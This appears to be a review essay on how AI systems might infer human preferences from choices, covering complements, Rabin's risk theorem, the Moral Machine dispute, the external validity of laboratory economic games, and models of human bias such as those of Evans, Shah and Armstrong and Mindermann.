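A single glove is worth nothing to most people, but a pair might be worth £10. Suppose an experimenter simplifies the task by offering one item at a time. A subject chooses 10p over the left glove, and later chooses 10p over the right glove. Both choices are sensible, but an observer who adds up the values of single items will conclude that the pair is worth less than 20p to her. The observer would also overvalue two umbrellas, each worth £10 to someone who has no umbrella, because the second adds little once she has the first.

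Evans considers this problem in the third chapter of his thesis, using simple formulas that economists apply to quantities of goods. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, compare three of them. A and B are the amounts of two goods, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer has to infer:

| Relationship | Utility | Example | Effect of adding more of A alone |
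|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | wA + (1 − w)B | two brands of cherry soda | each unit adds the same amount |
| Complements | the smaller of wA and (1 − w)B | bicycle frames and wheels | adds nothing once there is enough A to match B |
| Cobb–Douglas | A^w × B^(1 − w) | days on a beach and days on a cruise | each unit adds less than the one before |

Left and right gloves are complements. With w = ½ and the utilities multiplied by 20, one pair is worth 10, and any number of left gloves without right ones is worth nothing.

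The observer's choice of formula affects what he learns from the same behaviour. Suppose someone who owns a bicycle frame chooses two wheels over a second frame. If the observer uses the substitutes formula, he concludes that she likes wheels and buys her two more. With the complements formula, he would realise that she wanted the wheels to complete a bicycle and doesn't need more.

People seem to take some of this into account when they think about each other's preferences. Bergen and colleagues described a character's choice between two bundles to 480 people online and asked which of two new bundles the character should take. In one story, John had chosen three days on the beach and four on a cruise over four days on the beach and two on a cruise. Participants said whether he should now take five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on the cruise. The same numbers appeared in stories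 about other goods, so any difference in the answers had to come from how the goods combined.

The matching formula fitted people's answers best in all four stories about substitutes and three of the four about complements. But the substitutes formula fitted better than the Cobb–Douglas formula in two of the three stories that Cobb–Douglas should have described. Simple rules of thumb, such as keeping the same ratio as in the first choice, predicted which bundle people would recommend about as well as the formulas did, but were worse at predicting how strongly people would favour it. So there is good evidence that people notice complements, but not that they calculate with these formulas.

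In this model, the observer knows from the start how the goods in each story are related. Bergen and colleagues don't try to explain how he could learn that frames and wheels go together. He could offer the subject different combinations, but there may be far too many to test. Twenty items have 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible bundles, and larger bundles are harder for the subject to evaluate. In practice, the observer has to use what he already knows about gloves and bicycles to decide which combinations to test.

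### Larger stakes

Most experiments on risk involve small sums because researchers have to pay out the winnings. Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that measuring someone's attitude to risk with small gambles and then applying the result to a large decision, such as how to invest her pension, can lead to absurd conclusions.

In standard expected-utility theory, people dislike risk only because an extra dollar is worth less to them the richer they are. Suppose that a subject, out of what seems like ordinary caution, would turn down a coin toss in which she could lose $100 or win $110, however rich she was. Rabin's theorem implies that she would also turn down a coin toss in which she could lose $1,000, no matter how much she could win.

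Roughly, the reason is that if she turns down the small bet, winning $110 must add less utility than losing $100 would take away. The average dollar she might win is therefore worth less than 10/11 of the average dollar she might lose. Each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, so a dollar at the top of this $210 range must be worth less than 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom.

She would turn down the bet at any level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least a eleventh every time she gets $210 richer. By the time she is $21,000 richer, a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. Even an infinite prize can therefore add only a limited amount of utility. If a dollar at her current wealth has a utility of 1, the most she could gain is:

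210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

Losses work the other way, because each dollar becomes at least 10% more valuable with every $210 she loses. If she lost $1,680, which is eight steps of $210, she would lose at least:

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,400

This is more than 2,310, so she would not risk $1,680 on a coin toss for any prize. Rabin's more careful calculation lowers the figure to $1,000. If an assistant learned her attitude to risk from her $100 bets and assumed that she maximised the expected utility of her wealth, it would refuse any investment on her behalf with an even chance of losing $1,000, however large the possible gain.

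One reply is that a subject's choice in the laboratory doesn't show what she would do if she were much richer. Rabin emphasised how little he assumed about the utility function, but the statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a blog post (2005) that Rabin made a fairly strong assumption about preferences, which is that the person turns down the small bet at a wide range of wealth levels. If she would accept it once she was $5,000 richer, the value of a dollar could stop falling so quickly and the absurd conclusion might not follow. This limits what an observer can infer from one refusal. The reply doesn't help much if she would turn down the bet at most levels of wealth, which seems plausible for many people.

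Another reply is that people care about gains and losses, not just about how much money they end up with. Someone who feels a $100 loss more keenly than a $110 gain can turn down the small bet whatever her wealth, and still accept a chance to win a fortune. Economists disagree about whether this is a version of expected-utility theory or a departure from it. Changing the theory in other ways may not be enough, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to a broad range of alternatives to expected utility.

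The formula u(x) = x^a in the £8 example avoids Rabin's result because x is the prize, not the subject's total wealth. But to use the formula outside the laboratory, the observer has to decide what x should be. Someone who thinks about her savings every day will see many losses, and may want to avoid shares altogether. If she thinks only about the balance she will have in thirty years, the daily losses matter much less. An experiment with one gamble can't distinguish these attitudes, because the gamble produces only one gain or loss.

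Some preferences also change with the size of the prize. If u(x) = x^a, multiplying all the prizes by 20 shouldn't change which gamble a person chooses. Holt and Laury tested this by running their price list with prizes up to 90 times larger, and people chose the safer gamble more often as the real prizes grew. Their choices changed much less when the larger prizes were hypothetical, so experimenters can't simply ask people to imagine high stakes.

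### Long-term plans

Many preferences only become visible over months or years. Suppose an experimenter offers a student with no upcoming exam an hour of television or an hour with her course notes, and she chooses television. The experimenter correctly concludes that she doesn't enjoy reading the notes, but misses that she wants to be an engineer and will read them every night for a year to become one. Removing the exam prevents the experimenter from mistaking studying for a pleasure, but it also removes the student's reason to study.

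Records of everyday behaviour can be just as limited. Steinhardt and Evans expect most available data to be short snapshots of many people. If one person is studying and another is resting, they might have different goals, or they might be at different stages of the same plan. Comparing people of similar ages and backgrounds may help, but it is unclear whether this would be enough.

Some companies follow the same users for years, but they mainly see what those users do online. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a student goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. The company records this, but is much less likely to record her taking the exam, passing the course and getting an internship as a result. Her emails might fill some of the gaps, but the record would still contain far more of the work than of the reward, so an observer could easily conclude that she reads for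 fun.

A complete record wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a false theory can still predict well. In the earlier example, the theory that someone enjoys a boring task can correctly predict 99 days out of 100. The true theory might do better by explaining the details, such as why a student skips the chapters that won't be on the exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this is a reasonable objection, but they warn that more realistic theories don't always predict better. Linguists expected models that represented the grammatical structure of sentences to predict text well, but models that largely ignored this structure did better.

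They suggest that the observer could concentrate on the few predictions most closely tied to the person's goal. For example, if the exam is cancelled, a student who enjoys reading her notes will keep reading, while one who wants the qualification will probably stop. This observation is simple, but it is informative only if the observer sees it in the middle of a longer plan.

### Missing options

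A short list of options makes it easier to choose well, but it may not include what the person wants. This can matter a lot, as a dispute about self-driving cars shows. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) ran a website that showed people two possible accidents involving a self-driving car and asked which should happen. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Users tended to save larger groups and younger people, but they also favoured women over men and people of high social status over people of low status. Awad and colleagues argued that no simple set of ethical principles could settle such cases, and that society would need to agree on some principles before the cars became common.

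Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the website had produced some of these preferences by not offering equal treatment as an option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how companies should program the cars. One group had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women. A second group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

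If we treat each group as a single person with α = 1, we can use the softmax formula to estimate what an observer who saw only the forced answers would miss. Those answers imply that saving women has a utility about 2 units higher than saving men. If the few people in the second group who rejected equality split between women and men in the same proportion, equality has a utility about 4 units higher than saving women. The forced answers therefore reflect a real difference, but only between the two options that people liked least.

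In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the third option. The first two options mentioned killing people, but the third mentioned only treating their lives equally. Awad and colleagues pointed out that Bigman and Gray could have described the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

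Bigman and Gray had already tried to deal with this in a second study of 843 people, where they reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Still, 92.6% chose this option for gender and 84.7% for social status. But Awad and colleagues noted that, on half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. The wording clearly mattered, though it can't explain why such large majorities wanted cars to ignore gender and status.

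Awad and colleagues also argued that people could have expressed a preference for equality on the original website. Each pair of accidents differed in at least two ways, so someone who thought that cars should ignore age could have decided on some other basis. If millions of people had done this, the analysis would have found no preference about age. This is true, but the website gave users no way to state this preference directly. They would have had to work out for themselves that voting for equality meant making their choices unrelated to age over a series of accidents.

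Their best evidence comes from another part of the website, where users who had made 13 decisions could set a slider for each of nine factors, such as age or gender. The middle position meant that the factor shouldn't matter. Data from 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, younger people over older people, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was the middle position, which fits the fairly weak preferences in the original choices. The sliders started at positions based on each user's earlier decisions, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question.

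Social status was the one clear exception. When choosing between accidents, people favoured sparing those of high status, but on the sliders they wanted cars to treat everyone equally. Awad and colleagues think the choices may have revealed an implicit bias that people would be unhappy to see cars act on. If so, an observer who relied on the choices would have mistaken a systematic error for a preference.

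The two teams still got different answers about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's subjects wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while most slider users favoured the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have settled preferences about such unfamiliar questions, in which case each method could be capturing a different part of what they think. Offering more options doesn't remove that difficulty, but it reveals a reason to doubt the forced choices that those choices alone would not have shown.

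### When to accept more errors

A harder question can be worth asking even though it produces more mistakes. Suppose the observer wants to know whether an emergency doctor has c = 0.1 or c = 0.3, and thinks each is equally likely. The doctor's random errors follow the softmax formula with α = 20. If a patient has a 90% chance of a heart attack, either type of doctor will almost certainly treat him, so the observer learns almost nothing. If the patient has a 20% chance, either type has a 12% chance of making the wrong decision by her own standards. But if she treats him, the probability that her c is 0.1 rises from 50% to 88%, and if she treats three such patients in a row, it rises to more than 99%.

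This works because the errors are random. If a more complicated task produces systematic errors that the observer can't identify, he should prefer the simpler task, unless what it leaves out would mislead him even more. For example, a subject who likes to seem generous might always value a pair of gloves at £2 more than the £10 it is worth to her, but her valuation would still be much closer to £10 than the sum of two accurate valuations of single gloves.

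How much to simplify a task also depends on what the system will do with the answers. If it only has to choose which song to play next, a few quick comparisons between songs may be enough, and asking about whole playlists would mostly add noise. If it has to invest someone's savings, the experimenter has a good reason to use larger sums and longer delays, even though people find such decisions harder. She can add these one at a time, starting with a simple gamble, then raising the stakes, and then delaying the payment. If the subject's answers become inconsistent, she will know which change caused it.

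## Do preferences measured in the laboratory predict behaviour outside it?

A system that learns preferences from simple tasks will use them for other decisions, such as how to manage someone's savings. It therefore relies on what economists call external validity, the extent to which an experiment's results hold outside it. Economists have tested this by observing the same people inside and outside the laboratory.

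Laboratory behaviour may help predict who is more generous in ordinary life without showing how much they give. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, describe a study by Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier, who compared people's donations in an experiment with their donations to the same charities in ordinary life. The two were somewhat correlated, so the experiment partly preserved the ranking of people from least to most generous. But people who had never given to these charities before gave away 60% of their money in the laboratory, which made that figure a very poor measure of their generosity in ordinary life.

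The direction of an effect may also hold outside the laboratory even when neither the ranking nor the numbers do. For example, if people give more in the laboratory when they are watched, they may also give more on the street when they are watched, even if the amounts differ.

An observer can rely on a fitted utility function only if its numbers are accurate outside the laboratory. Suppose he has concluded from the £8 gamble that a subject's utility for money is x^0.76. She may be more cautious than her neighbour, and she may get more cautious as the stakes rise, but an assistant can't work out from those two facts how much of her money to put into shares.

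### Why people may behave differently in a laboratory

Levitt and List's doubts start from a simple model in which the utility of an action a has a moral part and a financial part:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the utility a person gets from the money she ends up with, and M is the moral cost or benefit of what she does. The variable v is the stakes, n is the strength of any social norm against the action, and s is how closely other people are watching. If a laboratory changes v, n or s, the same person with the same utility function will act differently there.

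The dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money with a stranger who has no say, can illustrate this. Suppose a subject has £10 and gives away g. She feels worse the further her gift falls short of an equal split, and being watched makes the feeling stronger:

U = (10 − g) − (s/2)(5 − g)²

Her best gift is 5 − 1/s if s is at least 0.2. If s is 0.25 when she is alone, she gives £1. If an experimenter's presence doubles s to 0.5, she gives £3. An observer who leaves s out of his model will think she likes to give away 30% of a windfall, when in private she would give 10%.

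In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues found that 22 of 48 subjects gave away at least $3 of their $10 under normal conditions. When the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List acknowledge that other experiments cast doubt on this result. List's own study of sports-card dealers is harder to dismiss. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, though the rules didn't require it. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, higher offers had little effect on card quality unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. The dealers' apparent preference for treating buyers fairly seems to have been largely a concern for their reputation.

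The evidence on stakes is less clear. In one dictator experiment, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20%, but another found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40. The effect of who takes part is also hard to judge. Most subjects are student volunteers, who may be unusually keen to please the experimenter. However, Costa Rican chief executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than students in a trust game, where one player sends money that is increased before it reaches the other, who decides how much to return. The executives may behave that way at work too, or the sums may have been too small to matter to them.

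Players' willingness to cooperate can depend a great deal on whether experimenters call the same game the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Subjects also bring in context that experimenters don't control, as the Orma of Kenya did when they recognised a public goods game as a harambee, a local collection for community projects.

The options and the time available also affect what people do. When players in the dictator game could take money from the other player as well as give it, they gave little. In another experiment, many people who shared their money when they had to play preferred to avoid the game when they could, and some paid to avoid it. In a field experiment with real jobs, an unexpectedly generous wage made people work harder for the first few hours but not afterwards. A typical laboratory session lasts about an hour, so it would have ended before the effect disappeared.

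Some of these differences can make people look less kind in the laboratory than outside it. A parent whose children are watching may face more scrutiny at home than from any experimenter, and people care more about their friends than about anonymous strangers. An observer therefore can't simply reduce every estimate of generosity by a fixed amount. Levitt and List think a laboratory estimate is better than none if a model is available to correct it. In the invented example, an observer who knew that s would halve outside could work out from the £3 gift that she would give £1 in private, but it is difficult to know that s would halve.

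### Camerer's reply

The experimental economist Colin Camerer thinks Levitt and List exaggerate these differences. According to Kessler and Vesterlund's *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015), he argues that experimenters can change almost any feature of a laboratory to match a particular setting, and that there is no evidence of poor external validity in experiments designed to do this. He also thinks external validity matters for experiments meant to forecast a policy's effects, but not for those meant to discover general principles.

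Kessler and Vesterlund disagree with that last point, because a general principle of behaviour has to apply somewhere else too. But they argue that most experiments only need to get the direction of an effect right. Suppose an outcome Y depends on many causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

An experimenter changes X₁ and holds the other causes of Y fixed. The effect will be the same size elsewhere only if it does not depend on the levels of the other causes and each extra unit of X₁ adds the same amount to Y. It will have the same direction elsewhere as long as increasing X₁ always moves Y the same way. The invented dictator meets the condition for direction but not the conditions for size. Her gift rises by £2 when s increases from 0.25 to 0.5, but by only £1 when s increases from 0.5 to 1.

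Levitt and List accept that qualitative findings probably carry over outside the laboratory, so there is less disagreement here than first appears. This agreement doesn't help much with preference inference, because a system that acts for one person, like Camerer's policymaker, needs to know amounts.

Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, takes a similar view of what experiments can show about a theory. Every theory leaves something out, so a wrong prediction about an exact number doesn't refute it. Changing one condition and checking whether behaviour moves as the theory predicts can be more informative. For example, theories of bargaining give a central role to impatience, but in one experiment people did not respond to the cost of delay as predicted. In others, they did respond as predicted to changes in what happened if negotiations failed. These results suggest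 that theorists had overrated impatience and underrated the risk of a breakdown.

Samuelson also discusses judging a theory by how much money subjects lose when they depart from it. In auctions, people often lose very little by bidding far from what the theory predicts. But someone who refuses £2 in an ultimatum game gives up £2 whatever she thinks the other player is like, which is hard to explain as carelessness. A utility function that includes only her own money probably leaves out something she cares about.

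An observer can test a utility function before relying on it by fitting it to a person's answers to one set of questions, then changing the stakes or the audience and checking whether their choices change as the function predicts. If the function fails this test in the laboratory, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere.

### Testing the same people twice

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) ran one of the most thorough tests, reported in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in one week at the London School of Economics. In the second session, the subjects played seven games, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games. At the end of the third, they collected £30 in notes and coins. As they left the laboratory, a research assistant asked some of them to help carry two boxes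 downstairs, others to lend him a phone, and the rest to donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. The subjects didn't know that these requests were part of the study.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared people's decisions in laboratory games with their behaviour outside the laboratory, where 88% carried boxes, 70% lent their phones, and between a third and 58% gave money, depending on the cause. Of the 48 correlations they calculated between the two, only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Decisions in the games correlated slightly better with a questionnaire about past good deeds, but none of those correlations was above 0.2.

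Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach significance only about one time in six, and detecting it reliably would take around 400 people. But the small samples are probably not the only explanation, because by a rough calculation, if all 48 true correlations had been 0.14, about eight should have been significant.

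The published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), includes a meta-analysis of earlier research. The average correlation between laboratory and field was 0.14, and 39.7% of the correlations were significant. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* gives slightly different figures for the experiment in the published version, with one significant correlation out of 40 and none after correcting for the number of tests.

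A correlation of 0.14 is close to useless for ranking individuals. If scores in both settings follow a bell curve, the more generous of two people in the laboratory will also be the more generous outside it about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Some games may predict behaviour better than the average suggests. In 2011, Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt reported that Brazilian fishermen who contributed more in a public-goods game also used nets and traps that let more young fish and shrimp escape. The game closely resembles the fishermen's problem, because each fisherman gains by catching more, but all of them lose if everyone does.

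Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez point out that journals tend to prefer positive findings and that most studies compare one game with one behaviour, so it is hard to know how many such results to expect. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) add, in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, that economists haven't agreed on which real behaviours each game should predict. A researcher can therefore easily explain a correlation, or dismiss the lack of one by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour.

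Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed 52 papers from five leading economics journals that used these games without any field data. In 34 of them, the researchers linked the games to settings outside the laboratory, including charity, tipping, taxation and military action. They also surveyed experimental economists, who suggested a similar range of settings. Researchers could use such a list to choose their comparisons in advance, which would make it harder to explain away a game's failure to predict behaviour. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla regard the games' external validity as largely unresolved.

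### How noise hides a relationship

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that preferences fail to carry over. Suppose each score is the sum of a person's stable tendency and some random noise. The noise doesn't change how the two tendencies vary together, but it spreads out the scores, and this lowers the correlation:

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability₁ · reliability₂)

Here r_true is the correlation between the stable tendencies. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from stable differences between people. Researchers can estimate it by giving people the same test twice and correlating the results.

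One donation on the street is probably an unreliable measure of generosity, because it depends on things like whether the person is in a hurry. Suppose a game has a reliability of 0.5 and a single donation has a reliability of 0.3. If the true correlation is 0.36, researchers will observe:

0.36 × √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14

So the true correlation could be moderate even though the observed average is only 0.14. But if both measures had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation would be only about 0.18. We can't tell which is closer to the truth without measuring the reliabilities.

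Improving the game alone would help only a little. Averaging four rounds with independent errors would raise the game's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8, but would raise its correlation with a single donation only from 0.14 to 0.18. Researchers also need to observe each person on many occasions outside the laboratory.

Even a reliable task may not measure preferences, since a pessimist who overweights the worse of two outcomes would get nearly the same score every month. But many risk tasks don't seem to be reliable. In 2017, Renato Frey and his colleagues gave about 1,500 people a large set of risk measures, including questionnaires, reports of real risky activities, and behavioural tasks such as choices between gambles. Answers to the questionnaires tended to agree with each other and were fairly stable when some of the subjects returned months later. Results from the behavioural tasks agreed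 poorly with each other and were less stable. Part of the questionnaires' advantage may come from people describing themselves the same way each time, whether or not the description is true. Still, the unreliability of the behavioural tasks is a problem for an observer who would use them to fit a utility function.

In a 2020 study of a representative Dutch panel, Gary Charness and three co-authors compared people's choices in risk tasks with their real decisions. Choices in the tasks were related to other financial decisions within the experiment, and simpler tasks did better than the most complex ones, which gives some support for simplifying. But the tasks didn't predict the risks people took with their money, health and jobs outside the experiment. Confusion about the tasks and noise may each explain part of this failure. Real decisions also depend on much besides attitude to risk, such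 as a person's income and what their employer offers.

### Mistakes outside the laboratory

All these tests use behaviour outside the laboratory as the standard for a good measurement. This makes sense if the aim is to predict behaviour, but less sense if the aim is to learn what people prefer. Researchers use simple tasks because people make more systematic errors elsewhere. Suppose a woman dislikes risk and wants to insure her house but never gets round to it. A task that measured her attitude to risk perfectly would predict her behaviour badly, and the researcher would count this as a failure of the task.

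A high correlation can be misleading for the opposite reason. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports three experiments that gradually made a dictator game more like a request from a charity collector. The researchers replaced the student recipient with someone in real need, had subjects earn the money they divided, and had them give it face to face. A few days later, the same subjects left another session with €15 in cash and met a woman collecting for charity in a university square.

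The game predicted donations better the more it resembled this encounter, and the improvement was large. This supports Camerer's view that experimenters can design a laboratory experiment to match the setting they want to predict. But none of the changes helped predict who would click on an emailed link about volunteering a few weeks later. The improved game may have measured how people respond to a collector in front of them more than how much they want to help others.

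People may give to a collector partly because they are embarrassed to say no. Someone who gives €2 to escape an awkward moment may not want an AI assistant to donate on her behalf every time a charity emails her. A game that reproduces the awkwardness will predict her donations to collectors well, but the assistant will learn little from it about what she wants. To separate embarrassment from a wish to give, a researcher could let people avoid the collector, or ask them afterwards whether they were glad they gave.

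### Using a utility function outside the laboratory

A system can take these doubts into account by pulling its predictions towards the average. Suppose people in a town give an average of £100 a year to charity, with a standard deviation of £50, and that donations follow a bell curve. One subject's generosity in the laboratory is two standard deviations above average. If r is the correlation between laboratory and field, the best estimate of her donations is 100 + r × 2 × 50, and the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is 50 × √(1 − r²):

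| Correlation | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £2 to £198 |
| 0.14 | £114 | £17 to £211 |
| 0.36 | £136 | £45 to £227 |
| 0.60 | £160 | £82 to £238 |

A system that treated her as equally unusual outside the laboratory would predict £200. With a correlation of 0.14, her score in the game should barely change the system's prediction. To make the predictions in the table, the system also needs the average for people outside the laboratory, which it can't get from the game.

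The same reasoning applies to the parameters of a utility function. Suppose many careful questions have established that a subject's a is 0.76 in the laboratory, with a standard error of 0.05. Suppose also that other people's values of a typically differ by about 0.3 between the laboratory and the setting where the system will act. The standard error for her a in the new setting is then:

√(0.05² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.30

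Asking her another thousand laboratory questions would shrink only the 0.05, which hardly matters. The 0.3 is invented, and a real system would need to estimate the true value from studies that follow the same people into the relevant setting. Researchers don't yet have good estimates of it for most simple tasks.

The difference between the two standard errors greatly affects what the system can safely do. In the earlier example of a 50% chance of £20, the system would be about 95% sure, using the laboratory error alone, that she values the gamble at between £7 and £9. With the larger error, the range runs from less than £1 to about £12. The system could still choose a guaranteed £15 for her over the gamble, because £15 is above the whole range. If the alternative were a guaranteed £6, the system would take the gamble if it relied on the narrow range, but with the wide one it would need to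 ask her first.

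## Is it better to model human error than to avoid it?

A utility function that fits a person's choices in the laboratory may fit her other decisions badly. An observer could instead watch those other decisions, including the mistakes, and try to infer which parts of her behaviour reflect what she wants. This requires a model of her errors, which he can write himself or have an algorithm learn from data.

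### Writing the errors down

The joint inference method that Evans and colleagues propose treats a person as a bundle of unknowns: her utility function, her beliefs, how steeply she discounts the future, how noisy her choices are, and whether she can foresee her own temptations. A "naive" planner expects to stick to today's plan, while a "sophisticated" one knows that she may feel differently later. Calling one complete set of these unknowns θ, the algorithm applies Bayes' rule:

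P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(actions | θ)

This works like the tea and coffee example, except that each candidate now includes a person's biases as well as their utility function. To find the probability that she prefers tea, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the candidates in which she prefers tea, whatever her biases.

Evans and colleagues tried modelling human error on maps of a small neighbourhood. On one map, a woman sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. She ignores a nearer branch of the same chain, so she probably didn't set out to get a doughnut.

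In their model, each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a little later, so a person can enjoy a doughnut and then regret it. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers and only one doughnut shop, which is 10 steps from the start. The café is 12 steps away, and k is 1:

| | Utility on arrival | Utility one step later | Value at the start | Value at the doughnut shop's door |
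|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 10 | −8 | 0.24 | 6.00 |
| Café | 4 | 4 | 0.59 | 2.33 |

The café is better overall, with a total utility of 8 against the doughnut's 2, so a naive planner heads for it but gives in to temptation at the doughnut shop's door. A sophisticated planner would foresee this and take another route. Even if the detour put the café 16 steps away, the café would be worth 0.46 to her at the start, still more than the doughnut. An observer who allowed only for random noise would have to treat her detour as aimless wandering.

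An observer can learn more from mistakes like this than from good choices. If someone with no bias walks past the doughnuts to the café, he learns only that she prefers the café, but if a naive planner sets out for the café and gives in, he also learns roughly how much she prefers it. If he knows k, the utilities of the doughnut, and that the café gives the same utility on arrival as one step later, he can infer that the café's total utility is above about 3, or she would have aimed for the doughnut from the start, and below about 21, or she would have resisted. An experimenter who removes every temptation loses this information. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, who found that an observer who knows what kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer her preferences better than if she were perfectly rational.

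Allowing for more kinds of error also means that more explanations fit the same behavior. Suppose the detour leads past a noodle shop that has closed. The woman may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The algorithm can't determine which is true from one walk, but it does track which conclusions go together. A strong liking for noodles helps to explain her route only if she also thought the shop was open.

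Because the characters on the maps were invented and had no real preferences, Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's answers with human judgments. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the character knew the area and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route. When 71 others wrote their own explanations without this background, they more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the algorithm's results also favored these explanations.

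In a third experiment, 50 people saw a character choose doughnuts twice and the café once. An algorithm that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the character preferred doughnuts. The full algorithm gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the people (27) agreed. These figures are close, but with so few people the margin of error includes an even split. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't simply count choices than that they agree with the full algorithm. People could also share a wrong idea of why others act as they do, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

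A larger difficulty is that somebody has to think of the right bias in advance. An observer whose model includes only hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the graduate student who missed a deadline enjoys writing through the night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical AI system that then deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

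### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by having an algorithm learn the errors. They describe behaviour as the output of a planner, which takes a situation and a reward function and returns actions. The planner contains all of a person's biases, and they represent it with a neural network. If they know the person's rewards and actions, they adjust the network until it reproduces the actions. They can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matches the person's actions on a new task.

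If the rewards and the planner are both unknown, the algorithm can explain any action by changing either one, so it needs assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They admit that this is a strong assumption, because people may have different rules of thumb for different tasks. They also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal in all of them.

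A task with a known reward works like Cason and Plott's $2 card. The observer knows what the subject should do, so they can attribute any departure from it to error. For the version that relies on near-optimal choice, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then let it adjust to the person's behaviour while it inferred the rewards.

They tested both versions on simulated people moving around grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people discounted hyperbolically, some were short-sighted, some were too confident or not confident enough about where a move would take them, and some were optimal. Each type came with and without softmax noise. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

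| How the algorithm treated errors | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed there were none | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax noise | 79.7% |
| Learned them from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from a perfect planner, then learned errors and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learned errors and rewards together with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning people's errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned imprecisely, which lowered its scores considerably. When the simulated person was optimal, the version with known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%. The exact planner did not model biases, yet it also beat the network on noise-free hyperbolic discounters, by about 96% to 91%. The grids probably made this easier, since an observer who sees where someone ends up can often find the best square without understanding her route.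 With noisy people the exact planner did much worse, and its average across all the simulated people was only 72%.

Shah and colleagues concluded that researchers need a middle ground between learning everything and assuming everything. For example, the model of limited computation that Jacob and his co-authors published in 2024 fixes the general form of the error and learns only how much computation each person uses. Better neural networks should also reduce the loss from inaccurate planning, but they would do little about the 2.6%, which comes from a missing assumption.

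### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why that assumption is necessary. Imagine a world with a single choice, between A and B, in which a woman always picks A:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | A | takes what she wants most |
| Minimiser | B | takes what she wants least |
| Fixed habit | A, B or neither | takes A whatever she wants |

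All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Giving her new choices won't either. Amin and Singh could learn more about an agent by moving the walls of its maze because they assumed that it acted optimally. Without that assumption, an agent that minimises the reversed preferences acts exactly like one that maximises the original preferences in every maze.

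Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this with a planner p and a reward function R, so that p(R) is what the person does. They define −p as the planner that reverses every reward before using it, which means that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that:

−p(−R) = p(R)

Reversing both the planner and the rewards therefore leaves behaviour unchanged. They also show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The fixed habit is the simplest example, because it ignores the rewards.

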